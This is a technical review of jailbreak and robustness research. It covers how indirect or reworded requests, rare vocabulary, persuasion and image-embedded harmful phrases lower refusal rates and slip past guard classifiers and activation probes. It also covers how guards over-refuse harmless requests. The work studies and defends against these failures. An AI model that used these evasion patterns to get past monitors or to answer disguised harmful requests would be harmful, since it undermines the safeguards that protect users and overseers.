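Each model answered 370 requests in five wordings, giving 1,850 answers, but answers to the same request aren't independent. Some requests are so blatant that a model refuses them in any wording. If a model treated all five wordings of each request alike, the 1,850 answers would contain no more information than 370. At a harmful compliance rate of 10%, the standard error would then be 1.6 percentage points, but a tester who treated every answer as independent would report 0.7.

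Real data fall between these extremes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives figures for a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, and grouping them by question gave 1.62.

Repeated answers to one prompt raise the same issue. If a tester asks n requests K times each, the variance of the average is

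(variance between requests + variance within a request / K) / n

Increasing K shrinks only the second term, so more answers per request can't make up for having too few requests.

A bootstrap over requests is a simple way to account for the grouping. The tester draws 370 requests at random from the 370, allowing repeats, and keeps all the answers to each one together. They calculate the result for this new set, repeat the process thousands of times, and take the range containing the middle 95% of results. Zhou and colleagues drew 5,000 such sets. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also resamples whole questions, because paraphrases of one question aren't independent.

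Judging errors can cluster in the same way. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, the native speaker rejected 68 Telugu labels, and 46 of them came from four prompts.

### Stable averages and unstable requests

Averaged over the five models, the refusal rate stayed between 75% and 82% in every wording, and harmful compliance stayed between 8% and 13%. Rewording hardly changed these averages, but the results for individual requests look quite different.

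| Model | Harmful help, original wording | Harmful help, worst single wording | Harmful help in at least one of five wordings | Newly unsafe | Harmless requests newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% | 10.0% |
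| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% | 18.0% |

A request is "newly unsafe" if it was safe in its original wording but got harmful help in at least one other. The percentages in this column, 5% to 13%, are shares of all 370 requests, although Zhou and colleagues describe them as shares of the requests that were safe to begin with. Shares of that smaller group run from 6% to 15%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was safer on average in every rewording. It gave harmful help with 55 requests in the original wording, compared with 53 in the paraphrase, 29 in Chinese, 24 in the mixed version and 27 in the indirect one. Yet 48 requests that had been safe became unsafe in at least one rewording. The average doesn't show this because requests that became safe offset those that became unsafe, while the newly unsafe column counts only the second group. The average is therefore the better measure of whether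 translation is a good attack, but the count is needed to find how many requests have some wording that gets through.

The union is the share of requests that got harmful help in at least one of the five wordings. Because the original wording is one of the five, the union can never be lower than the original rate, and a higher union isn't a finding by itself. It is more informative to compare the union with the rate for the worst single wording. If that wording caught every request that failed in any of the others, a tester could use it alone. This is nearly true for GPT-4o-mini, where the union is 9.2 points above the original rate and Chinese translation alone accounts for 5.9 of those points. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the worst single wording is the original, yet the union is 12.9 points higher, so different requests fail in different wordings and no single wording would find them all.

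Zhou and colleagues stress that the confidence interval for this gap is above zero for all five models. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the gap can't be negative, and a few requests that fail only under wordings other than the worst one will put the interval above zero. The size of the gap is what matters. For the two models with a measured noise floor, the five repeats of the original wording are good evidence that randomness in the answers didn't produce the gap.

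Errors by the judge are harder to rule out, since a request joins the union if the judge wrongly flags any one of its answers. In the comparison with GPT-4o, Claude flagged 2% to 3% of the answers that GPT-4o considered safe. If all of those flags were mistakes and fell independently across the four rewordings, they would make 8% to 12% of safe requests look newly unsafe. Three of the five models showed less than that, so the assumption is too pessimistic, and the human labels suggest that Claude was usually right. Some of the newly unsafe requests may well be judging errors, though, and the noise floor wouldn't reveal them, because near-identical answers tend to get the same wrong label. People could check for these errors by reading every newly unsafe case, since the table implies only 151 across the five models.

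On average, one of the five wordings found 53% of the requests in the union, and three found 85%. These figures can help a tester decide how many wordings to use, but they depend heavily on which wordings are in the set. Three of the four rewordings came from the same translation service, so they probably fail on similar requests. Adding a rare expression or a different style of paraphrase could enlarge the union and lower both percentages.

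### Inconsistent refusals of harmless requests

The same kind of inconsistency occurs among harmless requests. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) measures it with a dataset called ParaGuard. The dataset's 2,000 prompts come from three collections of requests that sound risky but are meant to be harmless, and each prompt has five generated paraphrases. Some paraphrases swap words or change the formality, and others make a key word softer or harsher.

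Software then checked that each paraphrase scored at least 0.60 against the original on a standard measure of sentence similarity, differed enough in spelling to count as a rewrite, and scored between 0.30 and 0.70 on a group of safety classifiers. These checks are loose. Two sentences can pass the similarity check because they share a topic and most of their words, even if they ask for different things. The classifier check keeps prompts that scored in the ambiguous range, but it doesn't confirm that they are harmless.

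Anonto and colleagues sent the prompts to nine models and classified each answer as accepted or refused by searching for refusal phrases, a method with the weaknesses described above. For each refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. They scored the refused prompt against each accepted one using three differences: how far apart the individual words are in the model's internal representation, how much the model's next-word predictions differ, and how much the prompts differ in how predictable they are to the model as a whole. The average score over the five neighbours is the prompt's Confusion Index. The Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75, and the Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of the index, which measures how much it varies from prompt to prompt.

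Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of prompts, 4.65% and 4.66%, but their Confusion Rates were 40.9% and 0.4%. Anonto and colleagues take this to mean that when Mistral refuses a prompt, it often answers near-identical ones, and that Qwen seldom does.

The contrast may not be so large. The average index was 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, with standard deviations below 0.04. A cutoff of 0.75 falls where many of Mistral's scores lie but just above nearly all of Qwen's, so a modest difference in the average becomes a hundredfold difference in the rate. A higher score also may not mean a worse contradiction. The score rises as the model processes the two prompts more differently, which could equally happen because the prompts really do differ. The accepted neighbours also don't have to be paraphrases of the refused prompt, so for a model that refuses most prompts, as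 the two Llama 2 models did, the nearest accepted prompts may be about something else.

The share of requests that a model refuses in some wordings but not in others is a simpler measure that avoids these problems. Zhou and colleagues report this share for their harmful requests, ranging from about 15% for the GPT models to 38.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Researchers could use ParaGuard's groups of paraphrases to calculate the same share for requests that a model should answer.

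## How models and guard classifiers respond to indirect wording

Translating or paraphrasing a request usually leaves its aim just as obvious, which may be why averages hardly moved in the 370-request study. Karne instead varied how explicitly requests were worded and found a much larger effect. One model answered 12 of 647 harmful requests when they were worded bluntly and 340 when they were worded indirectly. Guard classifiers also flagged fewer of these requests as the wording softened, so they caught the fewest when the model was most likely to answer.

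### Building the ladders

Karne began with 714 harmful requests from three public collections, Aegis 2.0, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Claude Opus 5 rated how explicit each request was, kept it as the indirect, direct or blunt version, and wrote the other two to complete a three-level ladder. Two Claude models then scored the explicitness of each version from 1 to 10 and checked that an answer to it would also satisfy the original request. Ladders that failed went back for rewriting, and 242 of the final 647 needed more than one attempt. Explicitness averaged 3.3 for the indirect versions, 6.2 for the direct ones and 9.1 for the blunt ones.

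The results exclude the other 67 requests. The rewriter refused 29 of them, mostly on biological topics, so some of the most dangerous requests are missing.

Two people checked 100 ladders, each containing a blunt, a direct and an indirect version of a request. They judged that all three versions asked for the same thing in 97% and 100% of ladders, and they identified the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. Guessing would put all three in the intended order 17% of the time, and they did so in only 38% and 33% of ladders, mostly because they rated the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. The contrast between indirect wording and the other two levels is therefore more reliable than the contrast between direct and blunt.

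The levels also differ in more than explicitness. Karne's instructions let the indirect version use a hypothetical, a story or an innocent pretext, and let the blunt version mention that the act is illegal or that the user hopes to get away with it. For the request to show feet, the indirect version might be "for a comic set on a beach, how might the artist show the heroine barefoot?" and the blunt one "draw her bare feet, and don't tell the people who run this site". The same drawing would satisfy both, but the second user has admitted to breaking a rule, which a person would reasonably consider when deciding whether to help. Some of the measured effect probably comes from motives that the wording states or hides. Length is a less likely cause, because the direct versions were the shortest (a median of 20 tokens, against 46 for indirect and 32 for blunt) but their results fell between those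 of the other two.

### From 12 answers to 340

Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, and counted a request as answered if at least one response gave harmful help. A second model, Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern.

| Wording | Answered by Gemma-4-31B | Answered by Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 12 (1.9%) | 27 (4.2%) |
| Direct | 71 (11.0%) | 114 (17.6%) |
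| Indirect | 340 (52.6%) | 482 (74.5%) |

The number of requests Gemma answered rose 28-fold, from 12 to 340, but the starting versions were blunter than many of the requests researchers normally use. Of the original requests, 335 were already blunt, 298 were direct and 14 were indirect. Gemma answered 60 of these originals, so softening their wording raised the number less than sixfold. That increase is the better measure of how far an ordinary safety test understates the problem.

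Gemma refused 344 requests in blunt wording but answered them in a softer wording. Karne calls these requests flipped. Gemma also refused 284 of them in direct wording and answered only the indirect version.

The flipped requests matter only if the answers helped with the original aim, and in most cases they did. Two automated graders compared the answers with the original request, and for 297 of the 344 flipped requests (86%), both rated at least one answer harmful. Two people then read 200 of the answers without knowing that Gemma might have received a reworded request. One labelled 198 answers and rated all of them usable for the original request. The other rated 194 of the 200 usable.

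### Why the average moved this time

Indirect questions led to less harmful help in Zhou and colleagues' 370-request study, but to far more in Karne's. Zhou and colleagues took one answer per wording, whereas Karne made eight tries and counted a success if any of them worked. With eight tries, even a 9% chance of complying each time would give a rate of about 53%.

The effect of this rule can be bounded. Each of the 340 answered requests got between one and eight harmful answers, so between 6.6% (340 of 5,176) and 52.6% of individual responses to indirect requests gave harmful help. For blunt requests, the range is 0.2% to 1.9%. A single response was therefore at least 4.7 percentage points more likely to give harmful help when the wording was indirect, and the difference could be ten times that. Because every wording got eight tries, the rule can make the rise look larger in percentage points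 but can't create it.

The rewordings differed too. Machine translation isn't meant to hide anything, while Karne's rewriter had to avoid explicit vocabulary and still keep every target, quantity and method from the original. Unlike Karne, Zhou and colleagues had no repair step for their indirect questions, and 18% had lost the original intent according to their checker, probably too few to reverse the result alone. The models were also different, and Zhou and colleagues cut answers off at half the length. Running both sets of rewordings on one model, with one counting rule, would show how much each difference contributes.

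### Guards that rank harm well and still miss it

Karne then gave the same text to four guard classifiers, with each threshold fixed so that the guard flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts. The table shows how many of the 647 requests each guard flagged, and how many of the 344 flipped requests it let through in a wording that Gemma answered.

| Guard | AUROC, indirect | Flagged, indirect | Flagged, direct | Flagged, blunt | Flipped requests passed |
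|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 40% | 89% | 99% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 54% | 88% | 99% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 59% | 74% | 76% | 153 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means that every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

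A guard can have a high AUROC and still miss most harmful requests, because AUROC covers every possible threshold and a deployed filter uses only one. Suppose every harmful request scores above 96% of harmless prompts and below the remaining 4%. The AUROC is then 0.96, but a threshold that flags only the top-scoring 1% of harmless prompts catches no harmful requests. WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.96 on indirect requests and flagged 54% of them. Its AUROC was higher than gpt-oss-safeguard's, but it let more of the flipped requests through.

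The guard classifiers also disproportionately flagged requests that Gemma refused anyway. When requests were worded indirectly, Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of those that Gemma refused and 4% of those that Gemma answered. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the figures were much closer, at 63% and 55%. This comparison is weaker than the one between wordings because it involves different requests, and Gemma may have answered the milder ones. Splitting the requests into eight harm categories didn't remove the difference, but severity can also vary within a category.

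A looser threshold helps some guards a great deal. At a false positive rate of 10%, WildGuard passed 39 of the 344 and Qwen3Guard 85, while Llama Guard 3 still passed 272. Karne reports that the guards on average pass more than a third even at this setting, but Llama Guard 3 accounts for over half of the passes. Few operators could accept flagging one in ten harmless requests, so the results at a 1% rate are closer to real use.

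The "1%" also depends on which harmless prompts are used to define it. When Karne took them from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations, the thresholds for flagging a request became stricter. WildGuard then passed 258 flipped requests instead of 177, and Qwen3Guard passed 330 instead of 245. The result for gpt-oss-safeguard is also affected by variation between runs, which changed its verdict for 17% to 25% of requests. Its count of 153 comes from a majority vote over three runs, and a separate calculation in the paper gives 162. These counts reliably show that indirect requests get past all four guards, but they are a poor basis for ranking guards with similar counts.

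### Probes and combinations of monitors

Some monitors use the target model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Karne trained two probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, on 3,000 labelled prompts. A third monitor, Latent Guard, checks whether a prompt's activations are closer to the average for 100 harmful prompts or for 100 harmless ones. At the 1% threshold, these three monitors passed between 259 and 270 of the flipped requests, more than every text guard except Llama Guard 3.

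Operators often run several monitors so that one might catch what another misses. If the system blocks a request whenever either gpt-oss-safeguard or WildGuard flags it, the number passed falls from 153 to 108. But the pair also flags 1.8% of harmless prompts. If gpt-oss-safeguard alone were set to flag that same share, it would pass 116, so adding WildGuard blocks only eight more requests.

When Karne held the combined false positive rate to 1%, no pair of this kind did better than the best single guard, and combining all seven monitors was worse, letting 184 through. Averaging the two guards' scores worked better than allowing either one to block, and reduced the number that got through to 133.

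Karne concludes that the monitors tend to miss the same requests. There is some evidence for this, since 15 of the 21 possible pairs did so more often than independent errors would predict. But the false positive limit seems to matter more. With a combined limit of 1%, gpt-oss-safeguard and WildGuard together let through 163 requests, while one guard alone let through 153. Even if their errors had been unrelated, the pair would have let through 149, only four fewer than the single guard. To stay within a shared 1% limit, each monitor needs a stricter threshold and so misses more requests.

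### How the harm reading falls

To find out why model and monitors fail on the same requests, Karne measured how the activations change with wording. The method starts with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The researcher records the model's activations at the end of each prompt, averages them within each group and subtracts one average from the other:

d = mean activations (harmful) − mean activations (harmless)

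The result, d, is called a harm direction. Projecting a new prompt's activations onto d gives a number, the harm reading, which is higher when the activations resemble those of the harmful prompts. Karne expresses the reading in standard deviations of the readings for the 10,000 harmless prompts. A monitor that flags 1% of those prompts would have a threshold of 2.1.

Averaged over all 647 requests, Gemma's harm reading was about 4.8 for blunt wording, 3.6 for direct wording and 2.1 for indirect wording, which put the average indirect request right at the threshold. For the flipped requests, the reading fell by 3.8 between the blunt version and the version Gemma answered. The reading along a refusal direction, which Karne built in a similar way, fell by 5.7. As the wording softens, the activations look less like those of a harmful prompt and less like those that come before a refusal, even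 though the request is the same.

These readings don't prove that the model judges the request to be less harmful, because the harm direction contains every systematic difference between the two sets of 100 prompts. If the harmful prompts were also blunter, the direction partly measures bluntness, and softer wording will almost certainly lower the reading even if the model judges the request to be just as harmful.

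Karne repeated the measurement inside Qwen3Guard, where the reading fell by 2.1 for the flipped requests. A threshold on this reading alone would have caught 13% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, while the guard caught 26%. So the guard's verdict depends on more than this one direction.

### Changing the activations without changing the text

A steering experiment can test whether explicitness affects the verdict. For half of the requests, Karne averaged the difference between Qwen3Guard's activations for the blunt version and for the indirect version. This gives an explicitness direction. Karne then added it to the guard's activations while the guard processed indirect requests from the other half, using only requests that Gemma had answered:

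new activations = old activations + α × (average shift from indirect to blunt)

The text stayed the same, and α set the size of the push. The table gives the share of requests that the guard flagged.

| α | Explicitness direction | Harm component removed | Direction from harmless requests | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
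| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

The guard went from flagging about a quarter of these requests to flagging all of them. Random changes of the same size to its activations had almost no effect, so simply disturbing the activations isn't enough to change the classification.

For the third column, Karne removed the part of the push along the guard's harm direction. The harm reading then barely moved, but the flag rate still rose to 57% at α = 0.5 and 85% at α = 1. Explicitness evidently affects the verdict through something other than the measured harm direction. Karne acknowledges that information about harm could be stored elsewhere in the activations, so this control can't show that the push contained no such information.

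The fourth column is the most informative because it uses no harmful content. Karne wrote ladders for 450 harmless requests and calculated the explicitness direction from those. This direction worked nearly as well as the original, which suggests that the guard treats blunt phrasing in general as a sign of harm.

The full push is stronger than the effect of real wording. It raised the guard's harm reading by 3.3, while the natural difference for the flipped requests was 2.1. The push at α = 0.5 raised the reading by 2.4, which is closer to the natural difference, so 91% is a more realistic figure than 100%.

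Karne reports steering only for harmful requests. A simple addition would be to steer harmless requests, such as those for recipes and holiday plans, along the same direction. If the guard flagged those too, the direction would be closer to a switch for the "unsafe" verdict than to one piece of evidence among several.

### Evidence that filters rely on particular words

Explicit requests usually contain words that are common in harmful training examples, so part of the effect could come from vocabulary. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for such words in the data used to train two guards, WildGuard and NemoGuard. They scored each word w against each label y (safe or harmful):

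LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

LMI stands for local mutual information. A word scores highly if it is common and if its presence makes the label more likely.

The top entries in WildGuard's lists included a question mark, "What" and "How" for the safe label, and "Write" and "Create" for the harmful label. The training data contained many harmless questions and many harmful commands, so the form of a sentence had become a clue to its label.

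Tasawong and colleagues then made meaningless strings from the 100 words most associated with harm. Both guards generally flagged more of these strings as the number of words grew, which didn't happen with random words. In a second test, they added words associated with safety to the end of 683 harmful requests. NemoGuard missed 135 of these requests, compared with about 40 implied by its usual recall (the share of harmful requests it catches). WildGuard missed at most 20.

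The same paper shows that keywords can't be the whole explanation. WildGuard caught 91.5% of the harmful requests in XSTest, even though 36% of the words in them are associated with safety in its training data and only 14% with harm. A guard that just counted words would miss most of these requests. Tasawong and colleagues also tried to subtract the influence of harm-associated words from the guard's score. Fewer of its flags were wrong, but its average recall fell from 93.6% to 86.3%, because those words are sometimes evidence of harm.

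Probes may have a similar weakness. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of some safety probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed lexical cues. This shows that the probes relied heavily on vocabulary, but losing that information would only lower their AUROC to about 0.5. An AUROC below 0.10 means that they ranked harmful prompts below harmless ones more than 90% of the time, so the edited text probably contained some new cue that reversed their rankings.

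*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) suggests how training could produce this reliance. Refusals in training data tend to be short and similar, and a few sensitive words predict them well, so the model learns this easy cue first. Its training errors then become small, which leaves little pressure to learn the harder connection between a request's meaning and its harm. The paper offers this explanation as an intuition, so it is less well supported than the experimental results on trained guards.

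### What happens when a harmful verb disappears

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied individual features inside two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, so researchers can often link a feature to a topic or a kind of word.

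One study found some features that mattered for refusal across every type of harm, and others tied to particular harmful topics. Suppressing the harm features reduced activity in the refusal features by about half in both models, while suppressing random features reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. Features for harmful topics therefore help trigger the refusal features.

The researchers then took harmful prompts that had been paraphrased to look harmless and had GPT-4o restate them openly. They compared the two versions in cases where the model answered the disguised prompt and refused the open one. In Gemma, the refusal features were 73% less active on the disguised version, and the harm features were 49% less active. In Llama, the reductions were 40% and 10%. Yeo and colleagues suggest that features which respond to specific words were less active because the disguised prompts replaced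 harmful verbs with vaguer ones.

In Llama, most of the activity in the harm features remained after the rewording, but the refusal features weakened. This would fit Llama detecting the harmful topic but not treating the request as one to refuse. In Gemma, detection of the harmful topic seems to have weakened.

Two features of the design make the effect of the verbs look clearer than it is. The researchers chose pairs in which a refusal had turned into an answer, so some drop in the refusal features was almost guaranteed. GPT-4o also added more than verbs; in one published pair, its restatement describes a data collection as unauthorised, while the disguised prompt had described it as analysis.

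### When harmless requests sound alarming

A filter that relies on certain words should also make the opposite error and block harmless requests that contain them. *XSTest* (2023) found this in several leading models of its time and attributed it to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to safety-related words. Those models are now old, and the four guards in Karne's study flagged very few of the same harmless prompts, even though they missed many indirect requests.

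Guards still wrongly flag harmless requests that sound risky, and they do much worse on OR-Bench than on XSTest. Both collections contain such requests along with harmful ones. Tasawong and colleagues tested WildGuard on both at its default threshold and found that 98.4% of its flags were correct on XSTest, but only 39.9% were on OR-Bench. Llama Guard 3 did better on OR-Bench, with 72.5% of its flags correct, but it caught 82% of the harmful requests there, while WildGuard caught 99%.

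XSTest and OR-Bench are hard in different ways. XSTest's prompts are plainly worded and resemble the harmless questions in WildGuard's training data. According to Karne, OR-Bench's prompts are indirect and close to harmful subjects, much like the wording people use to get around safeguards. A guard can therefore learn that "kill" is harmless in a question about software and still fail to tell a harmless question about a sensitive subject from a disguised harmful request. Reporting false positives on only one of these collections may be misleading.

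Both errors can occur in the same system. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) studies training meant to protect AI agents from attacks. The resulting defences missed 73% to 86% of attacks that avoided the familiar cues and wrongly flagged 25% to 71% of harmless content. Like *DeShortcut-Align*, the paper attributes these errors to training data in which trigger words predict the label too well.

### From indirect words to rare ones

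Karne's ladders vary explicitness but don't control how common the words are. The nearest large test of vocabulary is *SORRY-Bench*, which has 440 unsafe requests and rewrites each in 20 ways. The table shows how often eight models complied with the plain version and by how many percentage points this changed for four of the rewrites.

| Model | Plain version | Technical terms | Uncommon dialect | Slang | Question |
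|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +19 | +14 | +12 | +2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | +15 | +6 | +3 | −1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | +10 | +3 | +5 | +2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | +10 | +10 | +9 | −1 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | +17 | −4 | −4 | −1 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | +13 | −1 | −4 | −8 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | +16 | 0 | −11 | −13 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | +8 | +12 | 0 | −11 |

Technical terms raised compliance in all eight models. Each model gave only one response per request, so changes of two or three points could easily be due to chance, but even the smallest rise for technical terms was more than twice its standard error. Slang and dialect had mixed effects, and several of the smaller models complied less often when requests used them, possibly because they understood the requests less well.

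This is the best available sign that unusual vocabulary matters by itself, but it is limited. *SORRY-Bench* defines its variants by style, not word frequency. Technical requests also sound professional, so a model could treat them as legitimate work. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and a Stanford database now lists *SORRY-Bench* as saturated, meaning it no longer separates current models well. Persuasion had a much larger effect than vocabulary on the same requests. Adding arguments or claims of authority raised GPT-4o's compliance by 52 to 65 points, so a rewording that gives a reason for the request can easily mask the effect of a rare word.

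The evidence on keywords suggests that rare expressions may get past filters, since they avoid the familiar words just as indirect requests do. But models may not understand them. When *SORRY-Bench* put requests into codes and ciphers, compliance fell in seven of the eight models, mostly because they couldn't decode the text and produced nonsense. GPT-4o's compliance rose by 12 and 16 points for two of the four codes. A rare expression may likewise be useless to an attacker until a model can understand it, so the risk could grow as models improve.

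In Karne's tests, the share of requests that got no harmful help from Gemma fell from 98% with blunt wording to 47% with indirect wording. The tests involved no images, and the model had its maker's full safety training. The 65-point drop in the feet experiment is therefore not so large that it needs a special explanation involving images. The comparison is rough, because Karne counted any success in eight tries while Aerni and colleagues counted single responses, and because the phrase "secondary balance units" is rare as well as indirect.

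A direct test of rarity would keep each request equally explicit and replace only the name of the forbidden thing with synonyms ranked by how often they occur in a large collection of text. The tester would separately ask the model to define each synonym. If refusals fell even for synonyms the model could define, rarity would have an effect of its own, and if they fell only for synonyms it couldn't define, the cause would be a lack of understanding.

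## What else changes when a request moves from text to an image

Suppose a chatbot refuses the typed question "how do I draw feet?" but answers when the user attaches a photograph of feet and types "how do I draw this?" Besides adding an attachment, the second request removes the word "feet" from the text, asks a vaguer question, and requires the model to work out what the photograph shows. If the user asks for a drawing instead of instructions, the output also changes from text to an image. Some of these changes can raise the refusal rate and others can lower it, so the difference between the rates for text and for pictures doesn't measure the effect of modality alone, and a tester can't conclude from it that the safety training works on text and fails on images.

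### Harmful words leave the question

Many comparisons of text and pictures use MM-SafetyBench (2023), a test set of 1,680 harmful questions in 13 scenarios. MM-SafetyBench used a language model to write plain questions, then picked out the phrase that made each one harmful. It turned the phrase into a picture in three ways: an image generator drew it, software rendered it as text, or a single picture combined the two. It then rewrote the question to refer to the picture instead of containing the phrase. With the harmless stand-in, "how do I draw feet?" would become a picture of feet, or of the word "feet", with a question like "how do I draw the thing in this image?"

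A blocklist containing "feet" would block the first question and pass the second, even without the picture. A guard classifier that reads only text is limited in much the same way. For these filters, the rewording determines the result, and the picture only shows the model what the question is about.

A fairer text version would split the request in the same way, as in "Here is a word: feet. How do I draw the thing it names?" This keeps the indirect phrasing but removes the picture. If refusals fell as much for this version as for the picture version, the indirect phrasing would be enough to explain the drop.

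The rewriting also gives the questions a stock phrasing. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, found that models with safety training on image–text pairs did better on MM-SafetyBench than models with safety training on text alone. They attribute this to the phrase "the image shows", which appears in most MM-SafetyBench questions but was missing from the text training data. If they are right, part of the advantage of image–text training came from familiarity with that phrase.

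### Text that repeats the picture

Hu and colleagues' main finding is about the opposite fault, in which the text reveals what the picture shows. An example would be a photograph of feet with the question "how do I draw these feet?" A model can refuse this without looking at the picture, so its refusal isn't evidence of how it handles images.

Hu and colleagues measured how common this is by having a guard classifier judge the image–text pairs in four test sets, and then judge the text alone. Pairs that were harmful only with the picture made up less than 1% of each set. With GPT-4o as a second judge, the share was between 0% and 5%. The two models classed different numbers of pairs as harmful, but for both, the text alone was enough to identify nearly all of the harmful pairs.

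Training on text alone is therefore enough to score well. Hu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that reads text and images, on 2,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless text-only prompts. Its share of safe answers rose from 51% to 96% on two test sets and from 25% to nearly 100% on a third. A developer could take these scores as proof that the model handles harmful images safely, although it had learned only to refuse harmful sentences.

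Removing the harmful words from the text can make a comparison show a gap between text and pictures when the modality makes no difference, while repeating those words can hide a gap that exists.

Hu and colleagues then built their own set of 2,241 text-image pairs, in which the text is neutral and the harm becomes clear only with the picture. The table shows the share of safe answers on this set, counting both refusals and answers with an adequate warning as safe.

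| Model | Before safety training | Trained on text | Trained on image–text pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.6% | 14.0% | 21.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 8.7% | 14.7% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13.8% | 67.4% | 78.4% |

They conclude that models need training on pictures for this kind of request. Training on pictures did help more than text-only training in every row, but for Qwen2-VL, text-only training produced about five-sixths of the improvement. Most of that model's improvement must therefore have carried over from text to pictures, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that refusals learned in text don't transfer.

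The low scores don't show that pictures are the problem either, since neutral text is also indirect. On 200 of the pairs, Hu and colleagues replaced the picture with a written caption. Two text-only models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, then gave safe answers to 22.0% and 33.5% of them, so models evidently handle this kind of implied harm poorly even when everything is in writing. When captions replaced pictures for two models that read images, the share of safe answers rose from 16.0% to 22.5% for Qwen2-VL and fell from 17.0% to 11.5% for InternVL2.5. With 200 pairs, either change could be chance.

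### The same intent in a vaguer question

These cautions apply to the comparison Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made in *MMALIGNER*. They sent each of 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench both as plain text and as a picture with text.

| Model | Refused as text | Refused with picture | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.6% | 0.6% | 40.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.0% | 49.8% | 32.2 |
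| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% | 26.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% | 22.1 |

The four open models, in the first four rows, refused only 57.5% of the text requests on average. Their refusal rate fell by an average of 31.61 percentage points, so they lost more than half of their refusals.

The paper raises the possibility that this reflects "semantic dilution", meaning that the picture version conveys the harmful intent less explicitly and the model fails to recognise it. It uses two checks to argue against this. In one, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash compared the two versions of each harmful request and judged that they had the same intent in 97% and 98% of cases. In the other, GPT-5.4-mini examined the open models' answers to picture requests they had not refused. Between 83% and 98% of these answers addressed the harmful intent at least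 partly, and the rest were mostly off topic. The paper concludes that the models understood the requests and that their safety mechanism failed.

Two requests can have the same intent but differ greatly in explicitness, so the check on intent doesn't address the worry. Karne's annotators also found the same intent in nearly all the ladders, yet Gemma answered far more of the indirect requests than of the blunt ones. We would therefore expect agreement of 97% or 98% even if softer wording had caused the whole fall in refusals.

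The check also makes recognition too easy. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash recognised the intent when asked, although they were among the models that had failed to refuse many of the picture requests. As judges, they were told to look for intent and saw the plain version beside the picture version, so they could tell what the picture version was about. They had neither advantage when answering the request. The result shows that the models can recognise harm under favourable conditions, but a vaguer question may still explain why they don't do so unprompted.

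Few of the answers that were checked were off topic, so the models probably didn't misread most of the pictures. But an on-topic answer doesn't prove that the model saw the request as harmful, because a model can explain how to do "the activity in this image" while treating it as an ordinary question. The check also seems to have covered only some of the answers, since LLaVA-1.5 didn't refuse 966 requests but the percentages for its answers match a total of 118.

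Measurements inside the models leave the same doubt. Much as Karne did, *MMALIGNER* finds a direction in the activations that separates harmless text requests from harmful ones that the model refuses. It then estimates how far along this direction an input must be before the model refuses. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of the harmful text requests were past that point, compared with 43% of the picture versions. When the researchers pushed the activations for harmless picture requests in the same direction, the four open models refused 68% to 92% of them. An equally large push in the opposite direction or an unrelated one had little effect.

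This is good evidence that refusals learned from text still work when a picture is present, and that the harmful picture requests don't trigger them. It doesn't show that the pictures are the reason, because Karne's harm reading also fell when the wording softened in an experiment without pictures. A researcher could separate the effect of the pictures from that of the wording by measuring the activations for a text version with an equally indirect question.

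### A blank image changes refusals

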